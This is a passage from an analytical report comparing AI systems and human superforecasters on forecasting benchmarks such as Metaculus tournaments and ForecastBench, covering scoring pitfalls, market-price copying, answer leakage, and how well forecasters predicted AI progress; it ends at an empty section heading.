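There may also be a limit to how accurate any forecaster can be. Alexander quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that much of the error in geopolitical forecasting is unavoidable and that trained people are already close to the minimum. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them. If they are right, the bots' scores should level off about where they are now. If the bots are instead still improving and have only just reached the human level, they should start winning clearly. The two close seasons so far are consistent with both possibilities,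 and Alexander expects the next year or two to show which is correct.

### Individuals and teams

Metaculus also ranks people and bots individually. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. In summer, only four did, and the professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine.

These rankings are less reliable than the team comparison. In spring, the top professional averaged 25.3 points a question against the whole field (interval 18.9 to 31.7), and the top bot averaged 20.5 (interval 14.4 to 26.5). The more people and bots a ranking contains, the more likely luck has put some of them in the wrong order.

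The ranking also depends on Metaculus's use of total points, which rewards answering every question. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut came 15th in spring because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Ranked by average, it would have beaten six of the ten professionals, with 23.2 points. But with only 71 questions, that average has a wide margin of error (11.2 to 35.1), and it isn't strictly comparable with averages over more questions, even though the scores allow for difficulty.

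Points from different contests can't be compared directly, because they depend on the opponents. The winning bot in spring averaged 18.9 points against other bots. The combined forecast of Metaculus's users averages 14.8 on the main site, where it has ranked in the top ten over every two-year period since 2016. The bot's higher average doesn't mean it is better than the combined forecast.

No single bot matched the professional team. The top-ranked bot in spring scored −4.51 on its own, and the near-tie came from combining ten bots. Teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, but larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined.

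### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest that anyone can enter, with people and bots on the same leaderboard. According to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), a bot built by the company Mantic came eighth of 549 in summer 2025, the first bot to reach the top ten. Ben Wilson, who runs the bot contests, urged caution. The Cup had only 60 questions, many of the entrants were amateurs, and it awards points for coverage, which favours bots because they can keep a forecast going on every question.

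People took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Alexander says the contest had about 50 questions, including who would win Nepal's election and whether the US would attack Iran. In the summer Cup, bots took over the lead. The top five on 20 August 2026, with the contest still running, were:

| Place | Forecaster | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
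| 1 | laertes | Bot | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel | Person | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | Person | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi | Bot | 556.7 |
| 5 | manticAI | Bot | 533.0 |

Earlier that summer, Metaculus's users had put the chance that a bot would win at 15%. By November, Alexander was citing the Cup as a contest in which AI now equals or beats top human forecasters. Metaculus (2026) lists the autumn Cup as running until 1 January 2027, so it won't settle whether he is right until then.

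Luck plays a larger part in the Cup than in the matches against professionals. In FutureEval, a leading forecaster's points vary from question to question with a standard deviation of about 32. If the Cup is similar, luck alone would move a total over 50 questions by about 230 points in a typical season. Only 128 points separated first place from fifth in August. The Cup averages scores over each question's lifetime, which may make them somewhat steadier, but the order of the top five is still weak evidence of who is best.

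Few forecasters stay at the top for long, as one would expect when luck matters so much. Alexander compared the spring top ten with the summer standings in early July and found only two of the people and two of the bots in both. Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year, but they had more than 100 questions a season and the help of elite teams.

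The Cup is also partly a test of who has time to look things up, and most of the people in it are volunteers. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, describes its bot reading Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board and monitoring Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. An LLM can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, which is useful to anyone who needs forecasts. He compares the Cup's results to exhibition matches. The professionals in FutureEval are a stricter test because Metaculus pays them to spend time on every question, and they have not yet lost a season.

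## How much of the ForecastBench record rests on near-certain questions?

About half of ForecastBench's market questions were near-certain when forecasters answered them, with a market price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Market questions make up half of each round and half of the overall score, so near-certain ones account for about a quarter of that score even if every dataset question is hard. People and AI systems also answered different questions, so one side could have scored better because its questions were easier.

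### One round of people, many rounds of machines

Every two weeks, ForecastBench issues 500 yes/no questions. Half are market questions, which come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative and call for one forecast each. The other half are dataset questions, which software writes by putting figures from data series, such as share prices or monthly counts of riots, into fixed templates. Each dataset question calls for up to eight forecasts, with deadlines between a week and ten years away.

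On the main leaderboard, called the tournament, developers can use search, several models at once or any other help. The question set includes each market question's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. New systems appear on this leaderboard after 50 days, but a preliminary leaderboard ranks them earlier, using only dataset questions.

The superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 of them for nine days and gave each 20 random questions from a set of 200. About halfway through, the superforecasters could see each other's forecasts, discuss them and answer extra questions. Each question received at least three forecasts and about eight on average, and the median forecast counts as the superforecasters' answer.

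Only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The overall score gives these 57 the same weight as 521 resolved forecasts on dataset questions, so one market question counts about nine times as much as one dataset forecast.

### Headline results

The table shows how the superforecasters compared with the best AI system over time, with market and dataset questions combined.

| Published | Measure | Superforecasters | Best AI |
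|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Raw Brier score | 0.096 | 0.122 |
| October 2025 | Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| March 2026 | Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| March 2026 | Brier Index | 70.6% | 67.9% |

The superforecasters' scores all come from the same forecasts. They changed because more questions resolved and because the Forecasting Research Institute changed its scoring.

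In the 2024 results, Karger and colleagues scored unresolved market questions against the platform's latest forecast. If the crowd stayed at 30%, anyone who said 30% got a perfect score of 0. Even if 30% was the right probability, that forecast would have an expected score of 0.21 against the real outcome. This scoring made everyone who agreed with the crowd look more accurate than they were.

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in AI scores as a straight line and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. By March 2026, the projected date had moved to March 2027. Kučinskas and colleagues then switched from the Brier score to the Brier Index, which changed the date to May 2027 because a straight trend on one scale is curved on the other.

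The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that several systems had probably already reached parity with superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. One-sided tests of whether each system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. AI had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system now ranked above them on market questions too.

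These p-values don't establish equality, any more than the high p-values in Metaculus's contests do. The institute itself warned that the comparison with 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, that results could shift as more questions resolved, and that the overlapping intervals fitted parity better than a clear AI lead. Early leads have disappeared before. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but by mid-April Good Judgment found only one still there. (Seventeen submissions were above them by July, which would be harder to put down to luck.)

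The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have published results by early December. On 19 November, after talking to the institute's staff, Alexander still cited the July post as the evidence of parity.

### How much the easy half adds

Half of the resolved market questions analysed by Dominus, a pseudonymous forum author, were near-certain, with a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. The analysis covered 423,396 forecasts on these questions from 33 rounds, using data up to 11 August 2026.

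The market price on the day forecasts were due had an average Brier score of 0.077 over all the questions, a Brier Index of about 72%. If the near-certain prices were accurate, the market's expected score on that half of the questions was at most 0.0475, so its average on the other half must have been between about 0.106 and 0.154, an index of 61% to 67%. The near-certain questions therefore add between 5 and 12 points to the index a forecaster could get by copying the market.

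Some near-certain prices could be wrong because few people were trading, but ForecastBench reduces this problem by choosing questions with plenty of trading. This may also bring in easy questions, because a popular question can stay open long after news has nearly settled it.

### Forecasters against the market

Dominus averaged the adjusted scores on market questions, leaving out the constant the benchmark adds, so a negative average means the forecaster beat the market. The averages cover 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. Dominus estimated each margin of error by resampling the entry's questions 2,000 times.

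Of the 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without a correction, some entries would appear to beat the market by luck. Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of all discoveries. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position k, that is no larger than

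k × 0.05 / 527

That result and all those before it count as discoveries. A single entry would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to count as beating the market. Cassi's was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017. The limit is higher when many results point the same way, and with 442 losing entries it was about 0.042.

The resampling was too coarse to identify a lone winner because it could not produce a p-value below 0.0005. At least six entries would have needed p-values that low for any of them to count. But Cassi's p-value was eight times that minimum, so finer resampling would probably not have changed the result.

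Dominus argues that the uncorrected results for Cassi and the superforecasters still deserve attention because others had singled them out before the analysis. Cassi beat the market by 0.0220 (interval 0.0055 to 0.0403) and the superforecasters by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354). The argument is sound for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench chose as its human standard before they answered any of the questions. It is much weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled it out for its high rank on market questions and the test reused much of the same data.

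Selection could explain a lot of Cassi's lead. Before the correction, 90 entries were not significantly worse than the market. Suppose all 90 were exactly as good as the market, with independent errors as large as Cassi's. The luckiest would then lead by about 0.022 on average, which is Cassi's actual margin. The entries answered many of the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the expected lead from luck would be smaller. But Cassi still needs to repeat its result on new questions before anyone can be confident that it beats the market.

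Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the adjusted score uses a newer price, from the day forecasts were due. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843, so copying the older price exactly would count as a loss of 0.0076. On the published leaderboard, 239 of 273 entries scored no higher than the index for copying the newer price, but only 204 scored no higher than the one for copying the older price. Some of the 442 entries probably improved slightly on the older price, which is the one they were shown.

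### What seeing the price is worth

ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs of these forecasts from 30 runs. Including the price improved the score in 29 of the runs, by a median of about 16 points on the Brier Index.

| Forecast | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5% |
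| Baseline models with the price | 68.1% |
| The price they received, copied exactly | 70.9% |
| The price on the due date, copied exactly | 72.3% |
| Superforecasters | 75.6% |
| Cassi | 76.6% |

Baseline models that weren't given the market price did hardly better than someone who always says 50%, even though half of the questions were nearly settled. So a question can be near-certain to traders and still be hard for a model that lacks recent information. A model that is given the price doesn't need to do the research, but on average the models lost accuracy when their forecasts differed from the price.

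The experiment covers only ForecastBench's own models, which use simple prompts. A system that can search the web could find the price or much of the missing information itself, so including the price in the question set should help it less.

Bastani and colleagues had already reported that several models copied the prices. GPT-4.5, then the best AI system, submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Its forecasts differed from the prices by a median of half a percentage point and had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

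A high correlation with the market price is weaker evidence of copying when many questions are near-certain. Suppose 35% of prices are 2%, 15% are 98% and the rest are spread evenly between 5% and 95%. A forecaster who independently reaches the market's answer on the near-certain half, and typically differs from it by ten points on the rest, will have a correlation of about 0.98 with the price. The exact matches and the tiny median difference are better evidence that GPT-4.5 copied the market.

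The same problem affects attempts to tell whether newer systems copy market prices. Dominus found that 67% of the forecasts from one anonymous entry in the top 30 were within half a percentage point of the market price, as were 58% of those from another. Two careful forecasters would often agree that closely without copying when the price is 1% or 99%. A better test would leave out near-certain questions and check how often a system matched prices such as 37%.

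The superforecasters saw the market prices too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The comparison therefore measures how much people and machines could add to a price both had seen, not how well either would forecast without one.

Copying a question's market price can't fully explain the leading scores either, because even the newer price gets only 72.3%. But a system might combine prices from several sites. If a question comes from a site with few traders and a busier market covers the same event, copying the busier market's price could score better than the price ForecastBench uses. Developers don't have to publish their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much of Cassi's lead comes from using other markets' prices.

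Paleka and colleagues recommended in 2025 that benchmarks measure a system's advantage over the crowd. ForecastBench's market scores already do this, but its leaderboard doesn't show where copying the market price would rank. Dominus suggests adding that baseline. Readers could then compare Cassi's 76.6% with the score for copying the price in the question set, which is about six points lower, instead of with the 50% for always giving even odds.

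### A score that fell without new forecasts

The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3% on 9 April 2026 to 75.6% on 10 August because the reference set changed. On both dates, ForecastBench calculated their Brier score by subtracting their fixed lead of 0.0173 from the market's average score on the reference set at the time. That average rose from about 0.056 in April to 0.077 in August, so the superforecasters' score rose from 0.039 (an index of 80.3%) to 0.060 (75.6%). The market had done worse on the newly resolved questions, perhaps because they were harder or because they produced more surprises.

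This change also affects how large the gap between people and AI appears. Good Judgment pointed out in April that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', at 0.059 against 0.039. If each kept the same lead or deficit against the market, the August average would put their errors at 0.079 and 0.060, and the AI's would be only a third larger. An easy reference set makes the percentage gap look larger because the errors being compared are so small.

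Cassi first overtook the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June. The changing average can't have caused that, since it moves every forecaster's score in the same direction and doesn't change their order.

### Did the superforecasters get a favourable mix?

Some questions are more favourable than others even after the market's score is subtracted. Dominus grouped the forecasts by how far the market price was from 50%. The average entry did best relative to the market where the price was closest to 50%, and the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead. Near-certain questions made up a smaller share of the superforecasters' questions than of the whole pool, which might have helped them.

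The superforecasters' lead over the market apparently didn't come from their mix of questions. The gap between question groups was only 0.013 among the 90 entries that were not significantly worse than the market, which are more like the superforecasters than the average entry is. Using those 90 as a guide, Dominus estimated that correcting for the mix would widen the superforecasters' lead by 0.0006, from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The correction is small because they had fewer near-certain questions but more in the middle groups, and the effects nearly cancelled out.

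The estimate assumes that accuracy varies with price in the same way for superforecasters as for the best AI entries. The groups are broad, and one contains half of all the forecasts, so the estimate may miss differences within a group, such as between questions at 1% and 4%. Even so, the correction would have to be many times larger to change the result. The small number of human questions is a bigger problem, because with only 57 the interval for the superforecasters' lead runs from almost nothing to twice the estimate.

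### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment disputes the claim that AI is as good as superforecasters. Its customers include governments and companies, and it would lose business if they believed the claim, so its arguments need checking.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published in July 2026, compares ForecastBench to a race that the superforecasters left two years earlier. The objection is fair, because AI developers have had dozens of rounds to improve their systems and now know the templates for the dataset questions. The institute had acknowledged in its caveats that the human forecasts were old, and it plans to update the dataset questions as well as hold the new superforecaster round.

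Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and under severe time pressure. This is only partly right, since they could discuss their forecasts for about half of the nine days. But they made their forecasts for a single date and couldn't update them as news came in, and the company says that even its smallest projects typically use at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice ForecastBench's average. A reader of the forum version of Bastani and colleagues made the opposite complaint, that comparing a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters was unfair to the model. (Cassi's system also combines several models, so this applies less to it.)

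Superforecasters have criticized the repeated AI entries. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a survey that the institute published in February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). But several said the benchmark's design would help AI do so, and one noted that with enough attempts, some system would pass by chance.

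Another objection is that the market questions, which the institute treats as the better test of judgment about novel events, include some that mostly require looking things up. Good Judgment gives the examples of whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can do well on both by consulting sports or climate records. Many market questions are also nearly settled. A high score on the market questions is therefore weaker evidence of judgment than the institute suggests.

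Good Judgment also complains that the July announcement didn't mention copying. The institute had itself disclosed the problem in October 2025, and it publishes a leaderboard without models that received the prices. It also told Dominus that it compares tournament entries with the due-date price because those systems have the tools to find up-to-date information. This scoring gives a system no credit for copying that price, but the announcement would have been clearer if it had shown how much the top systems added beyond the price.

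Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions as evidence that AI follows the market. The AI did about as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they gave a 100% chance of a cut, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was below 90%.

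That example is very weak evidence of skill, because the outcome was already close to certain. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' forecast of 100% beat it by a Brier score of only 0.0064 when the cut came. If the Federal Reserve had not cut rates, their log score would have been minus infinity. Forecasts of many such decisions could show that superforecasters do better than the market, but one correct forecast of 100% isn't enough to tell good judgment from overconfidence.

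Good Judgment adds that language models haven't matched superforecasters in its client work, though it acknowledges that the sample is small. It also cites the large lead of Metaculus's professional forecasters over bots. Wilson has since reported that this lead had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer 2026.

### Leaked answers

ForecastBench asks only about future events, but many other impressive results come from retrospective tests on questions that have already resolved. In these tests, the fact that a question has resolved can be a clue to its answer, and answers can also leak through search results and training data.

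Leaked answers and easy questions both improve a system's Brier score. Comparing the system with the market price exposes the effect of easy questions, because they improve the market's score too and the system's advantage stays small. The comparison doesn't expose leaks, because a leaked answer improves only the score of the system that finds it and so looks like skill.

Search engines are a common source of leaks. Researchers often limit results to pages dated before a cutoff, but the dates are unreliable because site owners update old pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated January but highlighted the prize.

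Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events through their ranking, because the search engine ranks old pages using newer information. Removing pages that mention later events doesn't fix this. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

Leaked information can improve scores by a very large amount. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) compares a model's forecasts after it was given different kinds of documents. When the documents contained no later information, its Brier score was 0.24, the same as without any search and barely better than always forecasting 50%. When they strongly hinted at the answer or stated it, the score was 0.108. The researchers chose those documents because they contained leaks,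 so scores should improve less in an ordinary retrospective test.

Even a small leak of answers can matter when the claimed lead is small. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presents a system that its developers say matched superforecasters on ForecastBench questions. According to the review *AI forecasting in 2026*, the system scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on two rounds that had already resolved. Leaked answers to 3% of otherwise typical questions could account for the whole difference. The reviewers don't accept such results as proof of parity and want developers to test their systems on future events.

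Models can also know about events after their official training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 could describe a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November when the prompt gave it a later cutoff. They couldn't rule out that the model had guessed, since the press had discussed the meeting in October. They suggest using only questions about events after a model's release, or at least a few months after its stated cutoff.

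*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how much this kind of leak has improved a score. It compares questions that resolved before the model's cutoff with later ones, whose answers can't have been in the training data. A model might do better on the earlier questions because they were easier, so the method adjusts for difficulty using something the model can't influence, such as the crowd's forecast at the time. It also adjusts for a model legitimately knowing more about the period just before a question than about a period long before it. It produces a leakage-adjusted score with a margin of error.

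### Raw scores from different question sets

Even without leaks, a raw score is hard to interpret unless readers know how hard the questions were. Within a single set of automatically generated questions, Bosse and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 on all 1,499 questions and 0.141 on a random 500 of them. On those 500, its score improved by 0.009, to 0.132, when it first received forecasts on several smaller, related questions. Comparing 0.132 with the full-set score of 0.134 would understate that improvement by more than a factor of four.

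Separately generated question sets can differ much more, because their writers choose different topics, thresholds and deadlines. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0.134 therefore doesn't show that it is worse than the superforecasters, whose adjusted score on ForecastBench was 0.086.

Generating questions from news reports after the event creates a further problem, because journalists mostly write about things that happened. Paleka and colleagues examined a set that Dai and colleagues had made in this way. One question was whether someone would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Dai and colleagues had added altered versions with the opposite answer, but even simple classifiers could get more than 80% of the yes/no answers right by exploiting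 such shortcuts.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (October 2026), a test on past questions, shows how misleading it can be to compare scores across benchmarks. With full access to the test's search tools, the leading group of models had a Brier Index of only 57% to 58%, but on the 54 questions with a matching Polymarket contract, the leading agents did about as well as the market. On ForecastBench's market questions, where half the prices are close to 0% or 100%, matching the market gives a Brier Index of 72%, and even baseline models that receive the price get 68%.

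## Does a good record carry over to questions about AI progress?

Most of the records discussed so far come from questions about politics, conflict, prices and sport, so they may be a poor guide to who can forecast AI progress. The fullest test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and specialists answered the same questions about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons.

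### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters, who had earned that title by forecasting geopolitical questions, and experts on the risks under discussion. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

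According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
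| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the superforecasters expected less change than the experts, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate.

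Overall, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So a good geopolitical record is still some evidence that a forecaster will do better than an educated amateur on unfamiliar subjects.

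However, individual forecasters did not beat a forecast of "no change" or an extrapolation of the trend. The institute says these baselines did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat "no change" and no evidence that it beat the trend.

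Because the set has so many quiet questions, equal overall scores are poor evidence that the two groups were equally good at forecasting AI. The four AI results favour the experts, but how strongly depends on how closely the results were linked. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts', which would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But better language models probably caused most of the surprises. If the results were so closely linked that olympiad gold guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would be the chance of gold, and the evidence would favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is probably between these two.

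The olympiad question also biased the average. It asked in which year AI would win gold, so it had an answer by mid-2025 only because the event came early. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, uses a simulation to show that even a perfect forecaster's probabilities look too low if analysts include events that happened early but leave out those that might still happen. Only 35 of 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions had deadlines after Lehmann collected the data, but including them raised the observed frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

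A fairer method would take every question about a date, calculate the probability each person gave to the event happening by mid-2025, and score that. Without the olympiad, the averages are 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts, so the gap between the groups doesn't depend on it.

The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risk to trust. They divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

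That result is weaker than it sounds, because 38 questions are too few to measure individual skill well. Suppose skill accounts for 30% of the variation in scores and luck for the rest, and the true correlation between skill and beliefs about risk is 0.3. The observed correlation would then be about 0.16, which is only two standard errors from zero with 169 people, so a moderate link could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the tournament does not support the claim that the best forecasters have shown the risks to be either small or large.

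### Forecasts made since 2022

Forecasters have since had several more chances to predict AI progress. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, asked its readers to forecast the coming year. The research group Epoch AI analysed the answers from 421 people. Most of those with experience in AI were fairly junior. Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

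| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
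| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans calling technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was too low on five of the seven measures, though only trivially on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The largest underestimate was of revenue, which grew almost fivefold in a year when many respondents expected it to double or triple. Some of the starting values soon went out of date. OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24%, so some respondents may have known about much of the year's gain on that benchmark.

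The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%, though three related questions are too few to judge the forecasters.

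A larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), lets researchers compare different groups over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to run the panel for three years.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from this panel and elsewhere with what happened. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, joined the panel in August 2025. On FrontierMath, he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, again well above average, but AI reached 53% a year early.

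Most panellists expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a person three hours. It reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. Experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what these leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

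The FrontierMath forecasts show that much of this progress was foreseeable. The AI Digest's readers correctly predicted a score of about 40% at the end of 2025. Months later, most of the LEAP panel expected a lower score than 40% even at the end of 2026. Optimism alone doesn't seem to explain the readers' success, since Epoch AI found that those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate overall than those who expected them later. Following the field closely may have helped more.

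### The Millennium Prize problems

The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve one. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The other groups gave similar answers.

People who gave low probabilities often pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in the 25 years since the prize was announced. That is a rate of about 4% a year. If the same rate held from September 2025, the chance of another solution would be 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, almost exactly the median expert's forecasts. Many experts used other arguments, such as DeepMind's claim to be close to a solution, but their median forecasts still roughly matched the pace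 of mathematics before AI.

In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. The old rate would have implied about 2% for the rest of the year. In September, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. (An event with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so one such surprise proves little.)

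Some of the low forecasts in LEAP partly reflected the prize's rules, which require at least two years between a solution's publication and the award. Several respondents thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible to meet, so their forecasts may understate how likely they thought a solution was by then.

AI specialists did no better on this subject. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. In 2025, Todd himself estimated a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

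### Forecasters who expected faster progress

Even forecasters who had just done well could underestimate how fast AI would progress. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026, the best model had an even chance of completing a software task that takes a person about five hours. The long-run trend implied that this would rise to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up.

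By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was weaker evidence than it first appears.

The scenario *AI 2027* erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised that figure to about 75% in July 2026. But even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was in fact earning around $65 billion.

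### Records on particular subjects

Good calibration usually extends across many subjects. *The knowability of the future* examines about a million resolved prediction-market contracts in 12 subject areas. Events priced at 30% happened about 30% of the time, and other prices were similarly accurate. But EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports that more detailed analyses found consistent overestimates or underestimates in some highly consequential areas.

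A pooled result can hide such errors, just as near-certain questions can hide overconfidence on a calibration chart. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket varies with the subject, the time left before the question resolves and the size of trades. Prices on political questions tend to be too close to 50%. Correcting for that bias on every subject would make some good prices worse.

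Metaculus has published a separate review of its record on AI. The site's ordinary crowd forecast had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes/no questions. A version that gave more weight to people with good records, and made the result more extreme, scored 0.182. For comparison, the crowd's average Brier score at the time of resolution has been 0.092 across 1,710 questions of all kinds.

Metaculus argues that AI questions are probably harder than most, which would make a worse score reasonable. It ran a simulation that assumed the crowd's forecasts were the true probabilities and drew new outcomes many times. The simulated score was worse than the real score of 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. So the real score was a bit worse than the crowd's confidence implied, but luck could explain the difference.

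The same review says that the crowd "robustly" beat simple baselines, but the baseline for these questions was a forecast of 50% every time. If about 30% of them resolved Yes, as on the site generally, forecasting 30% every time would have earned a Brier score of 0.21, and the ordinary crowd barely improved on that. The weighted forecast's error would still have been about 13% lower than that of the constant 30% forecast.

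Metaculus did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. The crowd's error on the continuous ranked probability score was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. That baseline is weak too, since anyone who looks up a benchmark's current score can rule out most of the range. Neither result shows whether the crowd could beat a forecast that extended the trend, which individuals in the XPT failed to do.

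### Language-model forecasters on AI questions

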